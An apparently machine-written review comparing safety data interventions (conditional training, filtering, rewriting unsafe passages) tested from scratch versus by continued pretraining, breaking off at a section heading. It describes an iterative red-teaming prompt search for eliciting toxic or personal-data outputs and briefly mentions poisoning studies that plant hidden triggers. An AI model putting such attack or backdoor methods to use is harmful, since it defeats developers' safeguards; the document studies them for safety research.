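# Studies that apply the same pretraining data intervention from scratch and by continued training

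## Two ways to test a change in pretraining data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge, and many of its behaviors, from the text its developers first train it on. Most of that text comes from the web, and it includes encyclopedias and recipes but also insults, home addresses, notes on dangerous laboratory work and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some safety measures change the text rather than the finished model. Developers can filter documents out, label them, rewrite them or add new ones. An intervention is any deliberate change to the training text or to how the model learns from it.

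The direct way to test an intervention is to train one model from scratch with it and another without it, then compare them. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, call this a controlled pretraining experiment. They praise its rigour but point out that a full training run is often too expensive to justify for a single question about model behaviour. The cheaper way, which far more laboratories can afford, is to take a model already trained on ordinary text and train it a little further on the changed text. It is less clear whether this gives the same answer, since the model has already learned what the intervention should have kept out. A few studies have run both experiments on the same intervention, or come close to doing so.

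### How training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, determine those probabilities. They are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and they start at random values. Pretraining adjusts them until the model assigns high probability to real text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write out the standard objective, which for a document of n tokens comes to

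log P(document) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

Training increases this sum. Engineers usually flip its sign and call the result the loss, so that lower is better. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The sum has no term for whether the text is worth imitating, so predicting an insult lowers the loss just as predicting a recipe does.

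The computer works through the text in batches. After each batch, it calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on batches of about 4.2 million tokens, so the first 500 billion tokens took 119,209 steps.

The learning rate affects how far the weights move at each step, and it follows a schedule. In those runs it rose during the first 1% of steps to a peak of 0.0003, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.000012, a twenty-fifth of the peak. Other developers hold the rate steady for most of the run and lower it near the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls this schedule warmup-stable-decay. The schedule matters for training a finished model further, because new text hardly moves the weights at the final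 rate. A higher rate lets the model learn more from the new text, but it also overwrites more of what the model knew. Researchers can limit this forgetting with replay, which means mixing some of the earlier text in with the new.

During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intermediate points. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use them to test a change in the data. A researcher loads the weights from one checkpoint together with the optimizer state (the running record of past adjustments that the training software keeps), edits some of the documents that came next, and trains over that stretch again. The researcher then compares the new model with the checkpoint that the original run reached at the same step. If everything else stays the same, only the edited documents can explain a difference between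 the two models, so the original run serves as the control and no separate control run is needed.

This requires a developer who publishes the intermediate checkpoints and the data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities, comes with both, and its training illustrates the stages a modern model goes through. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage with very long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant training it to imitate good responses, then training on comparisons between better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

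Some of the experiments on safety data intervene during midtraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an intermediate stage in which developers refine the quality of the data, adapt the learning-rate schedule and extend the length of text the model can handle. O'Brien and colleagues call the same stage annealing. In their runs the learning rate went back up at the start of the stage and then fell to zero, though other developers just let it decay further. Some people regard midtraining as the last part of pretraining, which is equally reasonable. "Continued training" can therefore begin partway through pretraining, at the start of midtraining, or after midtraining has ended, and these are rather different starting points. The earlier learning-rate schedule may also matter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised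 Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares schedules across pretraining and midtraining, and finds that models pretrained without decay perform better after supervised fine-tuning. If this holds generally, two checkpoints with the same knowledge may still respond differently to the same further training.

### One intervention, two experiments

For example, a study might remove every document that contains an insult. In the from-scratch arm, models start from random weights and never train on the removed documents. Models in the continued arm first train on the unchanged text, including the insults, and then train further on the filtered text.

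Each arm needs its own control, a model that went through the same training without the intervention. For the from-scratch arm, this is a second full run on unfiltered text. Both runs should train on the same number of tokens. Because filtering removes text, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count.

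For the continued arm, the better control is the same checkpoint after an equal amount of further training on unchanged text, with the same learning rate. Using the untouched checkpoint is a mistake because further training changes a model whatever the text. The learning rate often jumps, the mix of sources shifts, and the rate of insults may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the filter. A complete comparison therefore involves at least four models, two trained from scratch and two by continued training, and tests whether the gap within one pair resembles the gap within the other.

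### Two measures of agreement

Suppose a team has trained all four models and counts how many of each model's outputs contain an insult. These numbers are invented.

| Arm | Control | With intervention | Difference | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 80% |
| Continued | 6% | 1.2% | 4.8 points | 80% |

The share reproduced is the continued arm's effect divided by the from-scratch arm's effect, with each effect measured against its own control. Here it is 4.8 / 8, or 60%, so by this measure continued training understates the intervention's effect by 40%.

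The proportional reduction is the fraction of bad outputs that the intervention removes, or one minus the ratio of the treated rate to the control rate. It is 1 − 2/10 = 80% from scratch and 1 − 1.2/6 = 80% with continued training, so by this measure the continued-training experiment exactly matches the from-scratch result.

The disagreement comes entirely from the controls. Write S for the share reproduced, R for a proportional reduction and C for a control's rate of bad outputs. Then

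S = (R continued / R from scratch) × (C continued / C from scratch)

When the two controls have the same rate, the last factor is one, and the share reproduced is the ratio of the two proportional reductions. In the table, the continued control had a lower rate, perhaps because its last text came from encyclopedias, so there was less to remove. The error can also go in the other direction. If the continued arm had gone from 16% to 8%, the share reproduced would be 100%, but the proportional reduction would be 50%, compared with 80% from scratch.

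The better measure depends on its purpose. Estimating how many insults users will meet requires percentage points, but proportions are probably better for checking whether an intervention has the same relative strength in both settings. It seems sensible to compute both and to worry when they diverge.

The share reproduced and the proportional reductions can both look close even when the remaining rates of bad output differ greatly. Suppose both controls have an insult rate of 10%, and the intervention lowers it to 0.1% in the from-scratch model and 1% in the continued model. The share reproduced is 91%, and the proportional reductions are 99% and 90%, but the continued model still produces ten times as many insults as the from-scratch one. Where the bad output is rare and serious, the residual rate may matter more than either measure.

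Test scores also need to be adjusted for guessing, which would average 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. A fall from 65% to 45% is a loss of 31% of the raw score, but half of the score above chance.

The share reproduced is also noisy. It is a ratio of two differences, so errors in four separate models affect it, and when the from-scratch effect is small, the ratio can take almost any value. Repeating every run with new random seeds would show how large this problem is, but from-scratch runs are usually too expensive to repeat.

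### What a fair pair holds constant

For the comparison to be about the timing and length of training, and not about something else, the two arms should share five things.

- The objective: the rule by which the model learns from the text.
- The text: the same filtered, labelled, rewritten or added documents, or at least samples from one pool.
- The model's size and architecture.
- The dose: the number of training tokens to which the intervention applied.
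- The evaluation: the same questions and scoring, at the same stage. A base model from one arm and a post-trained assistant from the other are not comparable.

Real studies don't always hold everything but the timing constant. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used sixteen trial continuations per passage in their main continued runs but one in their from-scratch runs, which gave the continued runs a richer learning signal. A difference in results between the two kinds of run could come from the signal as easily as from the timing.

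Dose is on the list for completeness, but hardly any studies match it. Continued training takes little compute because the run is short, which also limits how many tokens it can include. A researcher could equalise the doses by putting fewer of the new documents into the from-scratch run, but that would change their concentration. Half a billion tokens of new documents make up half of a one-billion-token continuation but less than a thousandth of a 550-billion-token run. The mismatch is even larger with filtering, because the dose is all the text that passed through the filter. A from-scratch model can train entirely on filtered text, whereas a continued model trains on it only briefly, after training on data that included everything the filter would have removed.

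The two arms differ in three other ways. The intervention comes early in from-scratch training and late in continued training. The continued arm starts from a model that already has grammar, facts and something like opinions, while the from-scratch model starts with none of these. The learning rates also rarely match. Tan and colleagues used a peak rate 100 times higher from scratch (0.0005) than for continued training (0.000005). These differences can't all be removed, because the two arms would then be the same experiment. Since they usually vary together with dose, a difference in results between the arms does not by itself show what caused it.

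### What the two arms cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common approximation that appears in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 in their runs, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The multiplier hardly matters for a fixed model, because computation still grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

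In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens to study the effect of documents about AI. They put each run at about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a standard training chip. At $1.75 an hour, that is $35,000. If cost scales with tokens, training the same model on a further one billion tokens would take about 36 hours (20,000 / 550) and cost about $64.

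The 36 hours is probably a slightly crude estimate. The 20,000 hours it is based on include post-training, which inflates it. O'Brien and colleagues, with the same model size and number of tokens, calculated 15,632 hours for a run without post-training, or 28 hours per billion tokens. But the estimate may also be too low in other respects, because late-stage training often uses longer passages, which take more compute per token, and a short run spends a larger share of its time starting up and saving. None of this changes the ratio of about 550 to 1.

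That difference in cost limits what researchers can afford to check. Testing an intervention and its control with three random seeds each would take six from-scratch runs, which would use 120,000 hours and cost $210,000. Six continued runs of a billion tokens each would use about 220 hours and cost less than $400. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and say that limited resources kept them from repeating runs across seeds. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Larger models cost even more. Ettinger and colleagues used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch into a finished reasoning model, and they put the cost at $2.75 million.

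Continued training saves compute only if someone else has already trained a suitable checkpoint, and it saves less the longer the intervention is applied. Korbak and colleagues applied the intervention to one set of continued models for the entire second half of training, which saves only half the compute of a new run, even without counting the compute used to train the checkpoint.

Bordt and Pawelczyk save compute by putting ten unrelated experiments into a single training run of 210 billion tokens. They expect that changes to separate small portions of the text will not affect one another, and they check for interference beforehand with short continued runs. Their method therefore assumes that continued training is a fair guide to the full run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison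 Samples*. They resumed training from existing checkpoints because full runs required too much compute, and they note that such experiments can also assess how well resuming approximates training from scratch.

### Which studies qualify

A true pair applies one intervention to models of the same size in both ways, with a continued arm that begins from ordinary text. A near-pair varies the timing or the starting point but lacks one of those elements. Three studies are true pairs, one of them with a caveat:

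- Korbak and colleagues: labelling, filtering and related methods against toxic text, personal data and poor code style.
- Tice and colleagues: added documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AI systems.
- Tan and colleagues: rewritten continuations of unsafe passages. The main continued run has a different objective from the from-scratch runs, but simpler versions exist in both arms.

Four are near-pairs:

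- O'Brien and colleagues: filters against hazardous biology, in different strengths at different stages. No model goes from unfiltered pretraining to filtered text.
- Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*: a package of safety data that starts after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. The earlier phase uses only safe text, not ordinary text.
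- Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*: test questions planted in the training text. Models and data differ between the arms.
- Souly and colleagues: documents that plant a hidden trigger. The behaviour behind the trigger differs between the arms.

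## Conditional training and filtering for toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak and colleagues published the earliest true pair of from-scratch and continued training experiments in 2023. Their models were small even for that year, with 124 million parameters each, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. The small size made it practical to train from scratch with six training rules on each of three tasks, and then to run continued versions.

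The paper's best-known claim is that models should learn good behaviour from the start, because learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it works less well. Models that received the intervention from the start did score better, but they also received more of it than models that started late, so it is hard to say whether unlearning explains the difference.

### Three tasks and their automatic scorers

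Programs rather than people scored the training text, although the paper's title mentions human preferences. For toxicity, the team used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a passage is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Detoxify was trained mostly on short online comments, so the team split documents into sentences before scoring. For personal data, they used Scrubadub, which searches for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and also flags the names of people, places and organisations. For code, they used pycodestyle, which counts violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide.

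Every from-scratch model was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for a model of this size according to scaling research at the time. The toxicity and personal-data models were trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text, and the code models on 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

To test a finished model, the team generated 4,096 short texts from it without a prompt and averaged their scores into a "misalignment score", where lower is better. The units differ between tasks. A toxicity score of 0.0141 means that Detoxify assigned an average probability of 1.4%, which could come from a small number of toxic texts among thousands of clean ones. A personal-data score of 0.0013 means 1.3 hits per 1,000 characters. Many of those hits are harmless, since even a sentence about the mayor of Paris contains at least one, so the score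 probably reflects how often a model mentions people or places more than how often it reveals private information.

The same programs scored the training text and graded the models, so a model that had learned to produce bad text the programs miss would score better than it should. This could inflate the headline scores, but it applies to both arms, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less.

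### How conditional training works

Conditional training, the method that did best overall, keeps all the text and labels it. It has five steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. Give each segment a reward R, which is its score from the program with the sign flipped, so that zero is the best possible.
3. Compare R with a threshold t. If R is at least t, put a special "good" token in front of the segment. Otherwise put a "bad" token there.
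4. Train the model in the ordinary way on the labelled text.
5. To generate text, start the model off with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

Suppose a document reads "The bus was late. The driver is a moron." The model trains on the good token, the first sentence, the bad token and the second sentence, in that order. If x stands for a segment and c for its label, the objective for a document with n segments is

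log P(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σ [ log P(cᵢ | everything earlier) + log P(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything earlier) ]

This is the standard pretraining objective applied to a slightly longer document. The model still learns what an insult looks like, but it learns insults as something that follows the bad token. In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

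P(text | good) ∝ P(text) × P(good | text)

Starting from the good token therefore gives the ordinary distribution of web text, reweighted towards passages that the scorer would pass.

The thresholds were strict. A segment received the bad token if it contained a single detected piece of personal data or, for code, a single style violation. For toxicity, the appendix lists a threshold of 0.00056, apparently a limit on Detoxify's probability. In comments on a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Korbak and colleagues explain that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token. The other 95% included much harmless text, so "exceptionally clean" and "everything else" would be more accurate names for the two labels. The models still tended to produce toxic text after the bad token.

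Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment of a document worked substantially better than putting one label at the top, as earlier work had done. They also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability with almost no loss of alignment. They suspect that otherwise ordinary, unlabelled text was too unlike the models' training data.

### Filtering and the other objectives

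Filtering works on whole documents. If the average reward across a document's segments is above the threshold, the model trains on it as usual, and if not, the document contributes nothing:

L(document) = log P(document) if average R > t, and 0 otherwise

The team deleted the documents that failed the filter and trained the model on the rest in several passes, for a total of 3.32 billion tokens. If the thresholds in the appendix are limits on the scores themselves, they allow about one detected piece of personal data per 3,500 characters and one style violation per 420 characters. Filtering whole documents can remove a long, useful document because of a few bad passages, and it can keep a bad sentence among many good ones.

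The other three objectives change how much the model learns from each segment. Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally but lowers the probability of every token in a bad one by adding a term α log(1 − P(token)). Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so worse segments count for less. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R in that weight with R − V, where V is a running estimate of the reward expected at that point, so a segment counts for more when it is better than expected. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect.

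### What the from-scratch models achieved

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011, a drop of 92%. Measures of the worst outputs fell by about as much, so conditional training reduced severe toxicity as well as the average. With both conditional training and filtering, toxicity scores kept falling throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off.

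Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. Korbak and colleagues call filtering a strong baseline in the conference version of the paper. The two reward-weighted methods were only slightly better than ordinary training. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but helped little with the other two tasks.

To check whether the interventions had made the models worse in other ways, the team sampled 4,096 texts from GPT-3, a far larger model, or for code from its relative Codex, and measured the probability each small model assigned to them. Filtering scored worst of any method on personal data and code. However, this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, on unlabelled and unfiltered web text. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs run correctly, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when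 the models had 100 attempts at each problem. A filtered model can evidently differ a lot from the larger model and still write working code.

Conditional training lowered scores on language tasks only slightly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the models received some extra training, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 after ordinary pretraining, 71.4 after conditional training and 71.0 after filtering. Reward-weighted regression scored 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining.

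### Switching the intervention on late

For the continued arm, Korbak and colleagues started from checkpoints of the ordinary runs, taken after 1.66 billion tokens (half of the total) or 2.97 billion (about 90%). They then switched to one of the five objectives for the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 300 million tokens. The models therefore finished with about the same total training as those in the from-scratch arm. They also trained on the same data in the same order, which few later studies can match.

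The team restarted the learning-rate schedule at the switch, as is usual when training a finished model further, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each task and objective. For toxicity, the longer conditional run used the same peak rate (0.0005) and batch size as the from-scratch run. The continued runs used a peak rate of 0.0001 for personal data, instead of 0.0005, and 0.0001 for code, instead of 0.0008. On these two tasks the batches were also twice as large, so the continued models took half as many steps per token.

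The search compared settings by training loss, which does not measure how quickly a setting removes old habits. A higher learning rate might have removed those habits more thoroughly while making the model slightly worse at predicting the text. If so, the tuning made continued training look less effective than it could have been.

Conditional training was at a further disadvantage when it started late, because the existing model had never encountered the two labels. The team added them to its vocabulary and set their initial representations to the average of the other tokens', plus a little random noise. Even so, both alignment and general ability dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, which is 6% of the longer run and about a third of the shorter one.

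Even the shorter run, at 10% of training, was long for its time, and the longer one took 50%. The team note that work on instruction-following had spent between 0.2% and 1.6% of its training on the later stage. At 0.2%, a continued run on this scale would have lasted less than 7 million tokens, and conditional training would have stopped long before the models recovered from the new vocabulary.

The study also includes a suitable control for the continued arm, in which runs restarted from the halfway checkpoint and continued with ordinary training. The appendix lists the settings for these runs, and a chart shows their scores next to the others.

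### The scores of the two arms

The paper prints scores for the continued models only for the personal data task. The last column shows each score divided by the from-scratch score.

| Conditional training | Ordinary tokens first | Labelled tokens | Hits per 1,000 characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 3.32 billion | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| From the halfway point | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |
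| For the last tenth | 2.97 billion | about 0.3 billion | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The paper gives the length of the last run as "3.3B" tokens when it reports this score, which is almost certainly a typo for 330 million. A run of 3.3 billion tokens would have been as long as all of pretraining, and it would be strange for it to do worse than a run half as long. The paper's description of the experiment gives 300 million, and Korbak and colleagues give 330 million in their forum post. The error also appears in Korbak's thesis.

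The paper also describes training from scratch as "two to three times more effective" than the short continued run. The ratio of the scores is only 1.8, or about 1.9 at most after allowing for rounding. The phrase could be right if it refers to the reduction relative to the control, but ordinary training would then have to produce between 2.8 and 3.3 hits per 1,000 characters. The paper doesn't report that score or explain the basis for the phrase.

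This matters because the share of the from-scratch effect that the later runs reproduced can't be calculated without a control score. If the control scored between 2.8 and 3.3 hits per 1,000 characters, the short run reproduced a third to a half of the effect, and the run from halfway reproduced 67% to 75%. If the control scored 4, the shares would rise to 63% and 81%. These figures assume the same control score for all the runs, which is only approximately true after a restart. The order of the three models is secure, but the shares depend heavily on the control score, which appears only in a chart.

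For toxicity and code, the continued scores appear only as curves. In the curves, neither continued run matches conditional training from scratch on any task. Korbak and colleagues call the gap significant on toxicity and personal data, but don't say so for code. They are more careful in their introduction than in their results section, claiming "equal or (sometimes dramatically) better" alignment across the three tasks. Continued training evidently came closest on code style, possibly because style breaches are mostly local habits, like spacing and line length, which may be easier to change late than what a model tends to talk about. The from-scratch effect may also have been smaller there, leaving less room for a gap.

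Continued training could reproduce a large share of the from-scratch reduction in toxicity even if the two toxicity curves were far apart. For example, a score of 0.0033 after continued training would be three times the from-scratch score but would keep 83% of the reduction.

### Attacking the models

Unprompted text is an easy test, so the team also searched for prompts that would bring out the bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They began with a pool of prompts and scored each one by averaging the scores of 512 continuations from the target model. They then picked four prompts, favouring the most successful, and gave them as examples to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. InstructGPT wrote twenty new prompts, which the team added to the pool. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole search ten times for each model.

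On personal data, the from-scratch model needed ten rounds to reach the score that a continued model reached after one. That gap could reflect only a modest difference in starting scores if scores rise little from one round to the next. The paper doesn't say whether the comparison uses the longer or the shorter continued run. Across the tasks, training from scratch always held up better than the shorter run, but it only "tends to be" better than the longer one, which started halfway through training. The paper describes the difference as significant on toxicity and personal data but not on code.

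None of the models was safe against an attacker who kept trying. Scores were still rising after ten rounds for every objective, including conditional training from scratch. On toxicity, the most effective prompt scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. Conditional training also made personal data rarer in outputs on average, but the most effective prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058) than against the ordinary one (0.036). That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the conditional model presumably continued.

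### Comparing each objective with itself

Most of the paper's comparisons are between continued runs, whatever their objective, and conditional training from scratch. These comparisons show which recipe works best. They are less useful for judging continued training as a test of a data intervention, because a model that starts filtering late differs from one that starts conditional training early in both objective and start time. Appendix F charts each objective's score from scratch and after both lengths of continued training, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

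Korbak and colleagues conclude that the more an objective lowers the score, the more it tends to gain from being used from the start. They read this as further support for early intervention. But the same pattern would appear if continued training reproduced a fixed share of every effect. If that share were 70%, an objective that lowers the score by 10 units from scratch would lower it by 7 in continued training, leaving a gap of 3, while an objective that lowers it by 1 would leave a gap of 0.3. The stronger objective would have the larger gap even though continued training works equally well for both. To show that stronger objectives lose a larger share of their effect, the paper would have to report each gap as a proportion of the from-scratch reduction.

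Filtering is the objective closest to what developers do to their training text. It was among the most effective objectives from scratch, so if it follows the general pattern, it should also be among those that lose the most effectiveness when started late. The paper does not compare filtering from scratch with filtering started late.

There is also a mechanical reason to expect this. Deleting documents that a continued model has already learned from gives it no direct signal to stop imitating them, so the old behaviour fades only as the weights move to fit other text. Conditional training does better because it can teach an existing model to produce the unwanted behaviour only after the bad token. Unlikelihood training directly reduces the probability of that behaviour. If this is right, a short continued run is a harder test for a filter than for a labelling scheme, and a weak result for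 a filter in such a run is only weak evidence against filtering.

Continued training might rank competing methods correctly even when it gets the size of their effects wrong. A reader of the forum post by Korbak and colleagues suggested roughly this approach, testing methods by fine-tuning and then pretraining once with the best one. The paper gives the idea some support, since conditional training worked well both from scratch and in continued training. But differences between methods shrink along with the effects, so a short run could easily rank two similarly effective methods in the wrong order.

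### Unlearning or a smaller dose

In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues explain this with the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", which is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They say they don't have strong evidence for it. They cite earlier findings that language models retain their training data even while learning a new task, and that this retention is stronger in larger models. But they note that the training objective in those studies didn't reward forgetting, whereas theirs does, so the findings might not carry over.

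A more mundane explanation is that the models that received the intervention late also received less of it. The longer continued run had half the dose of the from-scratch run, and the shorter one had about a tenth. Korbak and colleagues lean toward this explanation in places. After the red-teaming results, they write that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" in training, which is a claim about dose rather than forgetting.

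The design can't easily separate the two explanations because total training was fixed at about 3.3 billion tokens. Each extra token with the intervention meant one less token of ordinary training beforehand, so models that got less of the intervention always had more to unlearn.

Korbak and colleagues describe the fall in scores during training as resembling a power law, in which each doubling of the tokens cuts the score by the same proportion. Between the short and the long continued run, the dose rose about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and the personal-data score fell from 0.0023 to 0.0018, or about 10% per doubling. By this rough calculation, one more doubling would bring the dose up to the from-scratch level and the score down to about 0.0016, compared with the 0.0013 that the from-scratch model reached.

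So on this estimate, a larger dose explains less than half of the gap between the from-scratch run and the longer continued run. The rest could come from the difficulty of unlearning, but it could equally come from the learning rate, which was five times higher from scratch on this task, or from the doubled batches. The estimate is also unreliable because it extrapolates from a power law fitted to only two points. It gives the authors' view some support, but not enough to settle the matter.

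Toxicity is the better task for separating these causes because conditional training used the same peak learning rate and batch size in the from-scratch run and the longer continued run. The gap still appeared, so a low learning rate can't fully explain it. The continued run had only half as much labelled text, so the smaller dose could still explain the whole gap.

Comparing the two models at equal doses would help explain the final gap between them. Halfway through its training, the from-scratch model had seen 1.66 billion labelled tokens, exactly as many as the longer continued model had seen by the end. If the from-scratch model was already cleaner at that point, the continued model's initial ordinary training must have done some harm. If the two were equally clean, dose would be enough to explain the final gap. The paper's curves include both points, but its text doesn't compare them.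 The comparison would be slightly unfair to the from-scratch model because its learning rate was still falling.

The appendix contains another experiment that holds the amount of conditional training fixed, this time only for toxicity. One model had ordinary training for the first half and conditional training for the second, and another had them in the reverse order. The authors plot both curves but don't discuss them. This too is an imperfect test of the hypothesis, because the reversed model trains on unlabelled text, including insults, for its last 1.66 billion tokens. If it ended up more toxic, the reason might only be that the most recent text has the most influence.

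The missing experiment would continue training from the halfway checkpoint on labelled text for the full 3.32 billion tokens. The model would then see as much labelled text as the from-scratch model, so any remaining gap would have to come from the earlier ordinary training or from the restart. Including the training of the checkpoint, this would take one and a half times the compute of a normal run, which is not much for a model of this size.

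The cause hardly matters to a developer with a fixed training budget. Conditional training from the beginning beat conditional training from the middle, which is reason enough to start early, at least for these tasks. (Sam and colleagues later found results that point the other way with a different package of safety data.) But the cause matters a lot to a researcher who wants to use continued training as a test that takes less compute. If the problem is dose, a longer continued run will move steadily towards the from-scratch result, and the researcher can extrapolate from two or three lengths. If the problem is unlearning, the run may level off before it reaches that result, and the extrapolation will be wrong. Korbak described the finding more modestly in the thesis abstract than in the paper, writing that feedback from the very start "tends to be more effective" than feedback during fine-tuning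 alone.

### Labels on part of the data in PaLM 2

Google used a related method in PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023. According to Korbak's thesis, the PaLM 2 team got good results on toxicity after adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This would reduce the amount of text the developer has to score and label. If labels on a small part of the data are enough, the effect must level off well before every token carries a label, so halving the dose should do little damage. Dose alone would then be a less plausible explanation for the gap between the two arms in the 2023 experiments.

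That inference needs details that Google did not publish. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training dataset and reviews what other developers disclosed about theirs, confirms that PaLM 2 used control tokens against toxicity but finds the description not detailed enough to reproduce the method. Google scored its text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, but did not state the threshold or whether it scored sentences or whole documents. PaLM 2 was also far larger than the 124-million-parameter models here, which are the size of the smallest GPT-2, and larger models often need fewer examples to learn what a label means. A small labelled fraction could therefore have been enough for PaLM 2 but too little for these models.

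## Rewriting unsafe passages in a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Tan and colleagues, a team at Meta, used a stronger model to rewrite unsafe passages and trained on the new versions, whereas conditional training keeps the bad text and labels it. Their model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about eleven times the size of the models that Korbak and colleagues trained. They tested two of their methods both from scratch and by continued training, with the same architecture. They also reported the score of the control for each kind of training, so the share reproduced can be calculated.

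For plain rewriting the share is 96%, which is near-perfect agreement. That figure is probably too high, because the from-scratch models wrote very poor text and the safety test tends to rate nonsense as safe.

### How the rewriting works

The method cuts each document at some point. Everything before the cut is the prefix, and the next 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) are the suffix. In ordinary training, the model would learn to predict the original suffix. Here, a rewriter reads both parts and writes a new suffix of about the same length, leaving the prefix unchanged.

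Suppose a forum post opens by abusing a neighbour and goes on to threaten him. The abuse stays in the training text, but the model learns to follow it with something calmer. Tan and colleagues see this as the advantage over filtering and over rewriting whole documents, because a model has no chance to learn how to steer away from unsafe text if its training contains none.

The rewriter is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant that was trained further because the ordinary version refused to rewrite unsafe passages. During that training, it received the full reward for a safe suffix only if it copied the suffix exactly. For an unsafe suffix, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score. After training, its output shared about 98% of tokens with safe originals and about 63% with unsafe ones.

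A second fine-tuned copy of the same assistant acts as the judge. For safety, it labels a single suffix as safe or unsafe without seeing the prefix. For quality, it compares two continuations of the same prefix and picks the more coherent one. It makes each judgment five times, and the averages are combined into one score.

The simplest recipe uses no judge. The model trains on the rewritten suffixes with the standard next-token loss, so only the text has changed. In the judged recipe, the model in training also writes its own continuation of the prefix, known as a rollout. The judge scores the rollout and the rewrite, and the model trains on the winner:

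L = −log P(y* | prefix), where y* is whichever of the rollout and the rewrite scores higher

Tan and colleagues call this reward-filtered negative log-likelihood, or RF-NLL. Early in training the rollouts are poor, so the judge usually picks the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge picks its rollouts more often. The method is a little further from a pure data intervention, since the training text now depends on the model.

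### The two setups

Both arms trained on documents from RedPajama, an open collection of web text, after a filter had picked out the unsafe ones. The filter's code, as printed in the appendix, flags a document only if it has at least five words from a list of obscenities and a tag from a blocklist of web domains. It probably catches profanity and pornography much more than, say, instructions for making weapons.

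| | From scratch | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained Llama 2, 1.4 billion parameters |
| Training steps | 21,000 | 2,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Warmup steps | 2,000 | 100 |

The continued runs used batches of 256 examples. If the from-scratch runs used the same batch size, they trained on about 5.4 million suffixes, or 690 million tokens, which is about ten times the 66 million tokens in the continued runs. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 100.

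Even so, 690 million tokens is very little for a model of this size. Korbak and colleagues trained much smaller models on 3.32 billion tokens, and the same ratio of tokens to parameters would require about 37 billion here. The from-scratch models also received the prefixes as input, but the training target was the suffix. The unsafe collection has 257,154 samples, so training from scratch made about 21 passes over it and continued training made about two, though a random cut can produce a different suffix on each pass.

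The from-scratch control is also unusual because it was trained only to continue documents chosen for being unsafe, whereas the continued control had all of Llama's ordinary pretraining first.

### Equal gains in points, unequal reductions

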